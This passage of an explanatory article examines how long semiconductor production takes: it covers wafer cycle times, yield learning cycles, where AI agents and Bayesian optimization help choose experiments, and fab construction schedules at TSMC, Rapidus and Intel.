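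The baseline was a first-in-first-out rule, under which each tool takes the lot that has waited longest:

| Rule for choosing the next lot | Change in throughput |
|---|---|
| Random choice | −21.2% |
| Shortest processing time first | +13.9% |
| Best AI agent | +20.7% |

A simple rule therefore accounts for most of the gain. The AI agent's throughput was only about 6% higher than with that rule, and the margins of error overlap. Fabs already use dispatching software, so the gain over first-in-first-out probably overstates what a real fab would get. The results cover throughput and tool use but not cycle time. A policy that favours short jobs could leave some lots waiting for a long time, and Yeganeh and colleagues suggest adding delivery dates in future work.

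Rahman and colleagues used an algorithm to find which steps delay lots most at a Seagate fab. The worst was an inspection step. They calculated that halving the waiting time there would cut the average cycle time by 7.2%, and doing the same at the five worst steps would cut it by about 19%. The records come from a real fab, but the savings are hypothetical, because the calculation subtracts half of the waiting time at each step without checking whether the lots would then get stuck at the next one.

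An unmanned fab would also remove the waits for operators and engineers. Rapidus has automated its transport and built its fab around new tools, but it still has staff. At Seagate, lots spent 51% of their 23-day cycle time neither in a tool nor in a rack. Removing all of that time would cut the cycle by about 12 days, to about 11, which is a rough upper limit on the direct gain. The actual gain would be smaller because the 51% includes transport and rework, which an unmanned fab would still have.

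Replacing people with machines could also shorten the queues, if the machines repaired tools faster and more predictably. In the single-tool example, halving the variability at 90% utilization cuts the time for a step from 10 times the processing time to 5.5 times. That gain depends mostly on robots that can do maintenance, which is much harder than carrying wafers. Without such robots, a fab that removed its workers would soon have more broken tools and longer queues.

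### Sooner is not the same as more

As in the TSMC example, a shorter cycle time brings wafers out earlier but doesn't by itself raise monthly output. If Rapidus reaches 25,000 wafers a month, each customer would get their first wafers 70 days sooner with a cycle time of 50 days instead of 120. By Little's law, the fab would also hold about 42,000 unfinished wafers instead of 100,000.

An existing fab that made the same change could finish the extra 58,000 wafers in a single burst if its tools had enough spare capacity. Otherwise, it would start fewer wafers until the number in the fab had fallen.

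A long cycle time also delays the first sales from a new process. TSMC planned to start mass production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2022, but its chief executive told investors to expect revenue from them in early 2023 because the wafers took so long to make, SemiAnalysis reported.

Shorter cycles can raise output indirectly. Engineers get their measurements back sooner, which helps them improve the yield. A fab can also use a shorter queue to make more wafers. If a single tool runs at 80% utilization with V equal to 1, each step takes five times its processing time. If better scheduling and maintenance halve V, the fab can keep utilization at 80% and cut each step to three times its processing time, or it can raise utilization to 89% and get 11% more wafers, each taking as long as before.

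## Why do new manufacturing processes need so many trial runs?

A new process needs many trial runs because engineers can't predict well enough how a thousand or more manufacturing steps will affect each other. Fixing one fault often exposes another, so they keep running trials until enough of the chips work. The total wait is the length of one run multiplied by the number of runs that must be done one after another.

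### What happens in a learning cycle

According to EE Journal (2009), engineers first decide what they need to know, then design an experiment and tell the fab's operators how to run it. The operators run the wafers, which produces a huge amount of data. The engineers use the data to work out what caused the result and what to change next.

Finding the cause of a failure is hard if nobody has measured the wafers along the way. Sutherland and Price, in *Process Watch*, imagine a batch of wafers that reaches the end of the line without a single working chip. With only 100 steps and two possible settings at each, there would be 2^100 combinations to try, or about 10^30. Fabs therefore inspect some wafers between steps. If the last good inspection was one step ago, the fault lies in that step, but if it was five steps ago, a fab may have to stop as many as ten tools while engineers look for the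 cause. The logic is sound, though Sutherland and Price work for KLA-Tencor, which sells inspection equipment, so they have a reason to recommend more of it.

People also add delays. Rastogi (1999), in *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment*, studied Intel's D2 fab in California, where a chip took about eight weeks to make and an experiment took between two days and a week to set up. Engineers spent much of the setup time waiting for signatures, and had to repeat the procedure if they changed an experiment. Some checks had a purpose, since a measuring device could flag an experimental change as a fault and shut down a tool.

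More delays come after the run, when test engineers, designers, process engineers and failure-analysis labs often pass data to each other by hand, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning*. The labs' findings don't always get back to the software that suggested where to look.

### How yield rises

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that any defect ruins the chip it hits. Then

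Y = e^(−A × D),

where Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip, and D is the defect density, or the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The table compares a small chip with one of eight square centimetres, about as large as the biggest AI processors.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
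| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

A process that is good enough for phone chips may therefore need many more learning cycles before it is good enough for large AI chips. Real yields also depend on the circuit design and the kind of defect, as IBTimes Australia's *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress* (2026) reports. Chip makers can rescue some large chips by switching off the faulty parts.

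TSMC has published yields for N2 on a test chip, a 256-megabit array of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Chip makers like to test new processes on SRAM because its repeated cells make faults easy to find. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* gives these figures:

| Date | N2 yield on the SRAM test chip |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Over 50% |
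| April 2024 | Over 80% |
| May 2025 | Over 90% |

N2 entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025, about two and a half years after half of these test chips were working.

Yield continues to rise once production starts. According to HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*, Intel vice president John Pitzer said that yield improves by an industry average of about 7% a month during a new ramp. He didn't explain whether he meant 7% of the current yield, which would take yield from 40% to 90% in a year, or seven percentage points, which would do so in about seven months. Futurum estimates that reaching a commercial yield after tape-out now takes about a year on advanced processes, compared with three to six months on mature ones.

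A fab can improve its yield every month even though each wafer takes about four months to finish, because it starts new lots every day and the learning cycles overlap. A fix to a step near the end of the route also helps wafers already in the fab. A fix to one of the first steps takes nearly four months to show up in finished chips.

Recent processes seem to be improving a little faster than older ones. Two quarters before mass production, TSMC's N2 had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TSMC also says N2's yield has risen faster than N3's did, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Defects in Intel's coming 14A process are falling faster than in any Intel process since the 22 nm generation of the early 2010s, but this comparison is uncertain because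 inspection equipment has changed so much since then.

None of these companies has shown how much of the improvement comes from AI. Intel's progress also has a simpler explanation. Its 18A process introduced a new type of transistor and a new way of supplying power at the same time. Its 14A process uses the second generation of both, so engineers have fewer new problems to solve.

### How many runs fit into a year

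A run of 2 nm chips typically takes 120 days, so only three fit into a year if each has to wait for the results of the one before, even if engineers analyse the results and set up the next run instantly.

Suppose they need two weeks for that work. The table shows how many successive rounds fit into a year with and without those two weeks. It uses the typical cycle time, Rapidus's two targets and the 12 days Rapidus needed to make and test its first transistors.

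| Length of a run | Rounds per year with two weeks of work between runs | Rounds per year with no time between runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 2.7 | 3.0 | 12% |
| 50 days | 5.7 | 7.3 | 28% |
| 15 days | 12.6 | 24.3 | 93% |
| 12 days (transistors only) | 14.0 | 30.4 | 117% |

Faster analysis by engineers makes little difference when a run takes four months, but it nearly doubles the pace when a run takes 15 days. Shorter runs and faster analysis therefore help more together than separately.

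If each trial run takes 120 days, only about six could be done one after another between TSMC's announcements of 50% and 90% yield on N2. TSMC probably completed more, since it can speed up trial lots by giving them priority, but it could still fit only a limited number of successive runs into that time.

### Learning more from each run

Engineers can test several settings in the same run by splitting a lot. For example, they might divide 24 wafers into eight groups of three, give each group a different setting at one step, and treat all the wafers identically at every other step.

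This helps, but doesn't fully replace successive runs. Suppose engineers are looking for the best setting within some range, and they can use each run of eight groups to narrow the range to an eighth of its size. After three runs, they have narrowed it to 1/512 of its original size. If they put all 24 groups into one run instead, they would narrow it only to 1/24. To match the three runs with a single run, they would need 512 groups, or 1,536 wafers. For two settings that affect each other, they would need 512 × 512 groups, or more than 260,000.

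Random variation makes trials on small groups of wafers unreliable. Bohn (1995), in *The Impact of Process Noise on VLSI Process Improvement*, examined yield data from five fabs and used simulation to estimate how often this variation would mislead engineers running split-lot experiments. The companion paper, *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reports high levels of variation in all but the best plants.

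Suppose yields normally vary from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and engineers test two settings on 12 wafers each. If one setting improves yield by three points over the other, it will look worse about 23% of the time. With four times as many wafers, the risk falls to about 7%. Engineers at a fab with less variation can learn as much from fewer wafers.

Engineers can also stop a run early. In a partial run, also called a short loop, wafers go through only the steps the engineers want to study. Process developers have often used these runs for a chip's wiring. *Yield learning and process optimization on 65-nm CMOS technology* describes how engineers extended them to the trenches that separate transistors, the gates that switch them, and their contacts. This helped the engineers find and remove defects sooner.

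But a partial run can't show what happens in the steps it leaves out. Rapidus's first transistors worked, but Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company missed its target of demonstrating working SRAM by the summer of 2026. An SRAM cell needs six transistors and the connections between them. It's unclear from the report whether single cells fail or only large arrays. Rapidus is also reportedly struggling with dust in its cleanroom.

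The company still plans to start mass production of its standard version by March 2028. But it has put off a high-performance version for AI until at least April 2028, according to a Nikkei report cited in UDN's *Rapidus出師不利*. The delays show how much work is left after the first transistors switch on, even with a process developed elsewhere. Rapidus based its process on one that IBM announced in 2021. It sent more than 150 engineers to New York to learn the process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

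### Trial wafers in a working fab

Trial wafers need the same expensive tools as wafers for sale. Intel's D2 was a development fab, but it also made Pentium II processors for customers on the same line, and three quarters of its staff did production work. Intel combined development and production partly to keep the cost per wafer down and partly to develop processes under realistic conditions.

The fab limited how many trial wafers could be inside at once. Lots on long-term hold didn't count towards the limit, so some engineers put lots on hold to make room for more experiments. Releasing those lots disrupted the schedule for everyone else.

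In Rastogi's simulation of D2's most important lithography tools, removing the priority given to trial lots made them wait much longer and hardly sped up production lots. This suggests that a fab short of tools can still run trial lots quickly, as it can other hot lots, if there aren't too many of them.

Intel ran several fabs as copies of one another, and all of them had to approve a change to an established process, so even a successful experiment didn't change production immediately. Keeping the fabs identical helped new ones ramp up quickly but slowed later improvements. AI could prepare and review the paperwork faster, but a company would still want evidence from wafers before it changed several fabs at once.

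A new process may also need new tools, and engineers can't start their first full run until those tools work. Converge Digest reports that Rapidus received its first EUV scanner in December 2024, made its first test exposures in April 2025 and started its first lot in June, half a year after delivery. Rapidus was also fitting out a whole new fab during that time.

Reliability tests take more time after the wafers are finished, because a chip that works on its first day may fail after a year. Engineers speed up ageing by running chips hot. A common test keeps them at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. To estimate how much normal use this represents, engineers often use the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up many chemical processes:

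F = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)].

F is how many times faster the chip ages in the test. T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, measured from absolute zero. E is the energy needed to start the process that damages the chip, and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts and normal use at 55°C, F is about 78, so six weeks of testing represents about nine years of use.

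A hotter test would finish sooner but could cause failures that would never occur in normal use. Engineers can overlap these tests with other work, but if a chip fails in the sixth week, they have to find the cause, change the process and test new chips.

### Could simulation replace the wafers?

If a computer could predict the yield of a process, engineers could do most of their learning cycles in software. An engineer who has spent more than three years building AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States argues that this won't work, even with perfect analysis of the data, for several reasons:

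- Steps affect each other in ways that models don't fully capture. A change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350.
- Defects can come from contamination, drifting equipment, uneven materials or a combination of these, and sometimes no sensor records the cause.
- Some faults appear only in volume, when the fab runs 1,000 wafers a day.
- Engineers discover new kinds of defects as production grows, and nobody can simulate a defect they don't know about.

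The SRAM test chip has about 268 million cells. If one cell in 100 million failed at random, engineers who tested a million cells would have only a 1% chance of seeing a failure, but just 7% of the full arrays would be free of faults. Spare cells can replace some of the faulty ones, but finding and fixing such a rare fault takes a lot of wafers.

The engineer also says that quantum effects make current simulations unreliable at these sizes. This is a weaker argument, because a simulation that can't predict everything can still help engineers choose a better next experiment. The other arguments show that a new process will always need some trial wafers, but not how many.

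Better records may also partly solve the problem of unmeasured causes. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* estimates that a lot on an advanced process can go through 1,000 to 2,000 closely linked steps and produce 300 to 800 gigabytes of data. In the past, fabs archived only samples or summaries, so engineers often couldn't trace a fault to its source. Ishimaru, an executive at Rapidus, likewise argued in 2024 that raising yield quickly by conventional methods was hard because equipment supplied too little data, and that AI can now extract useful information from much more. Rapidus has yet to show that this works in production.

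### Engineers against algorithms

Lam Research, an American maker of etchers and deposition tools, tested whether algorithms could choose experiments better than people. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) turned the development of one etching step into a computer game. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide. They set 11 parameters, such as pressure, temperature and gas flows, and a simulator showed them the hole they had etched and six measurements of the result.

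Each recipe cost $1,000 in imaginary money, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. The player who met all the targets for the least money won. A random recipe had about a 0.003% chance of success.

Six engineers with PhDs and three people with no relevant experience took part. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best senior engineer finished for $105,000. All the engineers improved quickly at first, then struggled to meet the last few targets at the same time.

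The computer players used Bayesian optimization, a method that uses past trials to estimate which recipe is most worth trying next. Kanarik and colleagues ran three such algorithms 100 times each. The algorithms had no prior information about etching and started with 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. One attempt that the team allowed to continue cost $739,000.

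The best results came when the winning engineer first narrowed the range of settings and an algorithm then took over. When the handover came too early, the algorithm usually cost more than the engineer working alone, while a late handover wasted money on expensive human fine-tuning. At the best handover point, the best algorithm reached the target for a median of $52,000, about half the engineer's cost.

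Cutting the cost from $105,000 to $52,000 didn't necessarily halve the time. The engineers submitted an average of four recipes per batch, which cost $5,000, so $105,000 would pay for about 21 batches. The algorithms submitted one recipe per batch, which cost $2,000. A budget of $52,000 would pay for 10 to 26 batches, depending on how much of it the engineer spent. In a real fab, where each batch has to wait for the previous results, the cheaper method could take just as long.

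The study covered only one step and used no real wafers, and its simulator still depended on earlier wafers because the team had adjusted it to roughly match experimental data. But the study showed that choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number of trials. It also showed that the algorithms lacked the engineers' knowledge of the process.

### Giving the AI some process knowledge

Language models can supply some of that knowledge, and a recent system uses one to improve masks. The software that calculates mask shapes can have thousands of rules for particular patterns. Engineers add rules when they find places that print badly, but each new rule can interfere with the old ones.

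Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VPEvolve*, gave this job to an AI agent. It read the manuals, edited the recipe, ran a commercial lithography simulator and kept notes on what it had learned from each attempt. The team measured how far the worst-placed edge in a pattern would print from its intended position, and allowed ten attempts on each of 20 small layouts. The averages were:

| Method | Error in the transistor gate layer | Error in the first metal layer |
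|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimization | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| AI agent | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Bayesian method could only adjust general settings, while the agent could also write rules for particular patterns. The notes did help, though. When the agent couldn't update them, the average error in the gate layer was 8.1 nm.

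This is good evidence that an AI agent can learn from a few trials. But the layouts came from a free 45 nm design kit, far from today's leading processes, and Li and colleagues made no wafers. If the gains carry over to leading processes, fabs would make fewer bad masks and might avoid some of the runs now needed to find them. NVIDIA's faster mask calculations, described earlier, save computing time before a run but don't by themselves reduce the number of runs.

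There is less evidence for AI that chooses etching recipes. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) reports an AI system that met targets for the same six measurements as Lam's game. For example, it produced an etch depth of 2,255 when the permitted range was 2,250 to 2,750. But the data was synthetic, so the result doesn't show how many wafers the method would save. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* proposes using AI to develop photoresists and processes together to reduce trial and error, but it doesn't show how much this would save either.

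### What AI shortens in each cycle

The total time for a series of learning cycles is

D = n × (r + h),

where n is the number of successive rounds, r is the length of a run, and h is the time people need between runs. AI can reduce h the most, because designing experiments, handling paperwork and analysing data are all computer work. It can reduce n by choosing better experiments and by catching some faults in simulation. It barely affects r, apart from the better scheduling and maintenance discussed in the previous section.

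Suppose a process needs eight successive rounds, with 120-day runs and two weeks of work between them:

| Scenario | Total time |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.9 years |
| AI does the work between runs instantly | 2.6 years |
| AI also halves the number of rounds | 1.3 years |
| Runs also shorten to 50 days | 7 months |

Halving the number of rounds would save far more time than faster analysis alone, but it is optimistic because it assumes that the saving in Lam's game would apply to a whole process, and to time as well as cost. The last scenario assumes a fab that works the way Rapidus hopes its own will. Even then, a six-week reliability test at the end would add about a fifth to the total.

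## How long does it take to build a fab?

A company in a hurry needs about three years to go from a fab's first drawings to volume production in Taiwan, and about four and a half in the United States. Volume production means regular output for customers, which then ramps up over another one to two years. Some well-known fabs are taking far longer, mainly because their owners have decided to wait.

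### From empty land to full output

According to *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for CSET by VerWey (2021), a fab needs a large plot, often hundreds of acres, on ground that shakes as little as possible. It also needs about 19 million litres of water a day and can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. Suppliers of special gases and chemicals want land nearby for their own plants. The owner has to secure all this and obtain permits before building starts.

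Engineers can design the building in the meantime. They start with the process, which determines the tools, and the tools determine how strong the floors have to be and where the pipes go. Builders can lay the foundations while engineers are still drawing the pipework.

Builders then put up the shell. A large fab typically takes about 600,000 cubic metres of concrete, 9,000 kilometres of cable and 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to a talk reported in Semiconductor Digest by Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has helped to build nearly 300 fabs. Concrete has to harden before it can carry the next floor, but on a site this big, crews can work elsewhere while they wait.

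Once the roof and walls keep out the weather, builders fit the cleanroom's air filters and the pipes for ultrapure water, gases and chemicals. They have to clean each area and supply it with power before any tools go in. Some tools arrive in many pieces. ASML says one of its EUV scanners fills 40 freight containers, which travel on three cargo planes and 20 trucks.

The typical fab Blaschitz describes has 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, or 100,000 in total. To finish them in a year, technicians would have to make about 270 a day. Engineers then qualify each tool by showing that it performs its step accurately every time.

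A full lot can start only once the fab has at least one working tool of every kind on its route, and it then takes the usual three to four months to finish. The owner can install the remaining tools later, so a fab may be selling chips from one part of the cleanroom while technicians are still connecting tools in another.

| Stage | What it has to wait for | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | A site and an outline design | 12 to 18 months for a large US project |
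| Design | A choice of process and main tools | Overlaps with permits and early building |
| Shell | Permits and drawings of the foundations | A year or more |
| Cleanroom and utilities | A weatherproof shell | Overlaps with the end of the shell and the first tools |
| Tool installation and qualification | A clean area with power | About a year |
| First finished wafers | One qualified tool of every kind | 3 to 4 months |
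| Ramp | Acceptable yield and the remaining tools | 1 to 2 years |

The shell and tool figures are Will Hunt's 2021 estimates, and the ramp figure is C.C. Wei's. The permit figure comes from a 2017 report by the US president's science advisers, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites in *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

The stages overlap, so adding up the rows would overstate the total time, but it would understate it if the tools came late. Some tools take longer to arrive than the shell takes to build, so the owner has to order them before the shell is finished.

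### Where the clock starts and stops

Building a fab in Taiwan takes an average of 19 months, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. In his talk, Blaschitz gave 34 months for Europe and 38 for the United States. In each case the period starts with permitting and design, but the two accounts differ on when it ends. Exyte puts the end at handover, when the builder gives the building to its owner, while Semiconductor Digest puts it at the point when the fab can start producing wafers, which would include installing the tools.

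Exyte's figure almost certainly ends at handover, not at the start of production. VerWey found that Taiwanese fabs took 21 months on average from the start of construction to the start of production. If Exyte's figure also ran until production, then permits, design, construction and tool installation would together take less time than construction and tool installation alone.

The 635 fabs in VerWey's data, all on new sites around the world, took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, to build. The table compares the two sets of figures.

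| Region | Exyte: start of permitting and design to handover | VerWey: start of construction to start of production, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | – | 19 months |
| South Korea | – | 20 months |
| Taiwan | 19 months | 21 months |
| Europe | 34 months | 23 months (includes the Middle East) |
| China | – | 23 months |
| United States | 38 months | 24 months (all the Americas) |
| Southeast Asia | – | 26 months |

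VerWey's figures show that US fabs took 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 days, or 30 months, in the 2010s. Taiwanese fabs took 642 days in the 2010s, and Chinese ones took 675. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* gives 736 days as the American figure, but this is the average for the Americas. Although the United States built most of the fabs in that average, it doesn't show how much US construction slowed.

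These averages probably understate build times a little. VerWey counted only projects that had reached production by the end of 2020, which excludes fabs that had stalled for years and were still unfinished. He also left out expansions at existing sites, which are common at TSMC and Samsung.

Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate of where American projects lose time. If installing and qualifying the tools takes 12 months everywhere, an American fab of the 2010s took 18 months from the start of construction to handover, and a Taiwanese one took nine. Subtracting these from Exyte's totals leaves 20 months of permitting and design before construction in the United States, and ten in Taiwan. About half of the 19-month gap would therefore arise before construction starts and half after. The split is approximate because the two sources cover different years and some tools are installed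 before handover.

The totals at the beginning of this section, 34 months in Taiwan and 53 in the United States, are Exyte's figures plus Hunt's estimate of at least 15 months from tool installation to volume production.

### Permits

American fabs need permits from several levels of government. When Samsung wanted to expand its fab in Austin in 2014, the US Army Corps of Engineers, a Texas state agency and the city all had to review the plans, VerWey reports. GlobalFoundries' fab in Malta, New York, was delayed because two town boards first had to change their zoning rules.

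The president's science advisers found in 2017 that air pollution permits were the main obstacle. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since set a six-month target for these decisions. If it met that target on a project that would otherwise have waited 12 to 18 months, the owner would save six months to a year, provided nothing else was holding up construction.

Permits can also slow a fab that is already running, since new equipment may need approval. Intel's fab in Aloha, Oregon, received a flexible permit that let it change equipment as long as its total emissions stayed below a limit. Intel made 150 to 200 changes this way and saved hundreds of working days.

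Subsidies created a further risk of delay. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they fund or approve. Privately funded fabs had mostly faced rules on air pollution and hazardous waste. But CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned in 2022 that money from the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy programme for chip factories, could bring fabs under NEPA as well.

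A full NEPA study, called an environmental impact statement, took 4.5 years on average between 2013 and 2018, according to CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS*. This average covers all kinds of federal projects, so it doesn't show how long a fab would have waited. Many projects need only a shorter assessment. But even a small chance of a four-year wait is a serious problem for a company that plans to build in two or three years.

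Congress has since changed the law twice. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 set deadlines of two years for a full statement and one year for a shorter assessment. The Building Chips in America Act of October 2024 then exempted many subsidised chip projects from NEPA, including those that began construction before the end of that year.

The second law mostly removed a delay that the subsidies could have caused. Fabs still needed the same air and water permits as before. The law also came too late to speed up the early work on fabs already under construction, such as TSMC's in Arizona and Intel's in Ohio.

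It also did not end local disputes. Tom's Hardware reported in *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* that environmental reviews and residents' protests were holding up a Micron memory fab in New York, an SK Hynix memory plant in Indiana and an Amkor packaging plant in Arizona.

Companies cause some permitting problems themselves. According to Trinity Consultants' *Permitting the Future*, they often announce a fab with a tight schedule before applying for any permits, and then have to hurry the regulators. Trinity sells permitting advice, so it has an interest in recommending that companies start earlier.

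Singapore's government does much of this work in advance. It prepares industrial estates with power and roads, and some have buildings designed to limit vibration. When a chip company arrives, it can start building almost immediately.

### Practice and night shifts

VerWey blames regulation for much of America's slowness, but his data suggest other causes as well. He measured build times from the start of construction, so time spent on permits before then can't explain why US fabs took 38% longer in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Waiting for permits during construction might explain part of the increase.

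Larger buildings don't seem to be the main reason either. VerWey looked separately at very large fabs, which can start at least 100,000 wafers a month. In Asia these took 655 to 731 days, much less than the American average for the 2010s, and the United States built none that large.

Lack of practice is a better explanation for the rise in average American building time. The number of new American fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while the number in China rose from 14 to 95. China's average building time fell by 72 days between the 2000s and the 2010s. But Taiwan's average rose by three months and then fell by two, even though it built about the same number of fabs in each decade. A few very slow projects could also have raised the American average a lot, since only 22 fabs were built there in the 2010s.

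Blaschitz says practice is a main reason Taiwan builds fabs quickly. He says Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the crews do the same work every day and don't need the details. When a company reuses a design, its engineers have also already found many of the mistakes. TSMC can reuse designs more than most companies, since it has nearly 20 fab projects under way worldwide, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

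Exyte proposes that less experienced builders use "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model of the fab before construction. This should catch some mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. But for a German fab, Exyte reports only savings in energy and operating costs, and doesn't say how many months the model saved.

Working at night can shorten construction even if the builders have no more experience. Suppose a site has room for 5,000 workers at a time, and each works eight hours a day for 25 days a month. One shift provides a million hours of work a month, so a fab that needs 35 million hours would take 35 months. With three shifts it would take about 12, if the builder could find 15,000 workers and they never had to wait for materials, inspections or each other. Real projects save less time, but the example shows that a fab can take years to build even when no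 single task takes that long.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced a fab in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2020, expecting to spend $12 billion and start production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021. President Biden visited in December 2022 to mark the arrival of the first tools (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*).

In July 2023, TSMC postponed production to 2025, saying it didn't have enough skilled workers to install the tools. But on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the fab had entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, within the original target year.

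The whole project took 53 to 55 months from announcement to volume production, close to the 53 months calculated above for an American fab. The individual stages match less well:

| Stage of the first Arizona fab | Time |
|---|---|
| Announcement to start of construction | 11 months |
| Start of construction to first tools | 20 months |
| First tools to volume production | 22 to 24 months |

TSMC began construction only 11 months after the announcement, about half the time in the rough split for an American project, although it must have done some planning beforehand. The last stage was the longest, taking seven to nine months more than Hunt's estimate of 15 months. This fits TSMC's explanation that it lacked people to install the tools.

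When TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022, construction had already started, and the company planned to begin production in 2026. In January 2024 it moved the start of production to 2027 or 2028. Mark Liu, then chairman, said that the choice of technology for the building depended partly on how much support the US government would give. TSMC later settled on 2028.

In January 2026 TSMC again moved up the start of mass production at its second Arizona fab, this time to the second half of 2027. Focus Taiwan reported that American customers had urged TSMC to hurry. By then the building was finished, and TSMC planned to install the tools that year. In October the company narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of its earlier schedule, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

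TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025. At the time, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* gave an expected completion date between 2028 and 2030. By October 2026, the fab was expected to contribute to output in 2028 at the earliest, sooner than TSMC's previous target, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*.

In January 2026, TSMC was also applying for permits to build a fourth fab and its first packaging plant in Arizona, and had just bought a second large piece of land. In July it raised its planned investment there by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Wei said on TSMC's earnings call that the schedule would depend on the market, and that the money would probably pay for at least four more plants.

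President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona expansion on 4 December 2026. The plan now includes ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026).

If TSMC's second Arizona fab starts volume production in the third quarter of 2027, it will have taken at least 55 months from the start of construction, compared with 42 to 44 for the first. Much of the difference is probably time when TSMC was in no hurry to fill the building. Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and was much more confident than a year earlier, but the second fab doesn't show that the company is building faster there.

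The time from first tools to volume production is a fairer comparison. The first fab took 22 to 24 months, and the second should take nine to 20, depending on when in 2026 its first tools arrived. This suggests that TSMC has become faster at the stage that went worst the first time, although it still has to meet its target date for volume production.

The third fab will be a better test, because TSMC has wanted it quickly from the start. It will have taken 33 months from the start of construction if it reaches volume production at the beginning of 2028, and about as long as the first fab if it does so at the end of that year.

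Later fabs on the site also have advantages that don't depend on faster building. TSMC already has the land and can apply for the next permits while it builds the current fab. If it finishes a shell early, as it did with the second fab, it can respond to a rise in demand without waiting for construction.

### Kumamoto

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took 32 months from the start of construction to volume production, about a year less than its first fab in Arizona. Construction began in April 2022, and contractors worked around the clock. TSMC held the opening ceremony 22 months later, in February 2024, and volume production started that December.

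Kumamoto was an easier project in one way, because it makes specialty chips, such as image sensors, with older processes that don't use EUV scanners, while the Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips. But that affects the choice and qualification of tools more than the construction of the building. The building probably went up faster more because of the night shifts and Japan's experienced contractors, since Japan also has the shortest average construction time in VerWey's data.

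Rapidus's fab in Hokkaido is another fast Japanese project, and it does use EUV. The company started its first lot of wafers about 21 months after breaking ground, but volume production comes much later. Rapidus plans to start mass production by March 2028, which would be up to 54 months after breaking ground. Most of the time between the first lot and mass production is for making the process work, and faster building wouldn't shorten that.

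TSMC's second Kumamoto fab shows how much a fab's production date can depend on the owner's plans. By January 2026 construction had started, but the company hadn't fixed the technology or the schedule, which it said would depend on customers and the market. By April it had told investors that it would make 3 nm chips there, with volume production in 2028.

### Intel in Ohio

Intel announced two fabs in New Albany, Ohio, in January 2022 and broke ground eight months later. It planned to start operating the first in 2025. It now expects to complete that fab in 2030 and begin operations in 2030 or 2031, with the second following in 2032, according to ABC News' *Intel again pushes back expected opening for semiconductor plant in central Ohio*.

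Intel may also have broken ground in Ohio later than it needed to. Engadget's *Intel once again delays its long-awaited Ohio chip fabrication facilities* cites a Washington Post report that the company seemed to be holding off to encourage Congress to pass the CHIPS Act.

Intel says it chose the later delays to save money. When it announced the dates of 2030 and 2031 in early 2025, it said it would build more slowly but could speed up if customers wanted the capacity. The amount of work on the site supports this account, although a company in financial trouble has a reason to describe a delay as prudent.

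Workers had spent 6.4 million hours on Intel's Ohio site by early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel delays $100 billion Ohio chipmaking site to next decade*. That is about 220,000 hours a month since the groundbreaking. At that rate, a large fab that needs 35 million hours would take 13 years. Finishing in 20 months would require eight times as many hours a month. This comparison overstates the gap because early construction needs fewer people than fitting out a cleanroom, but Intel was clearly not building as fast as it could.

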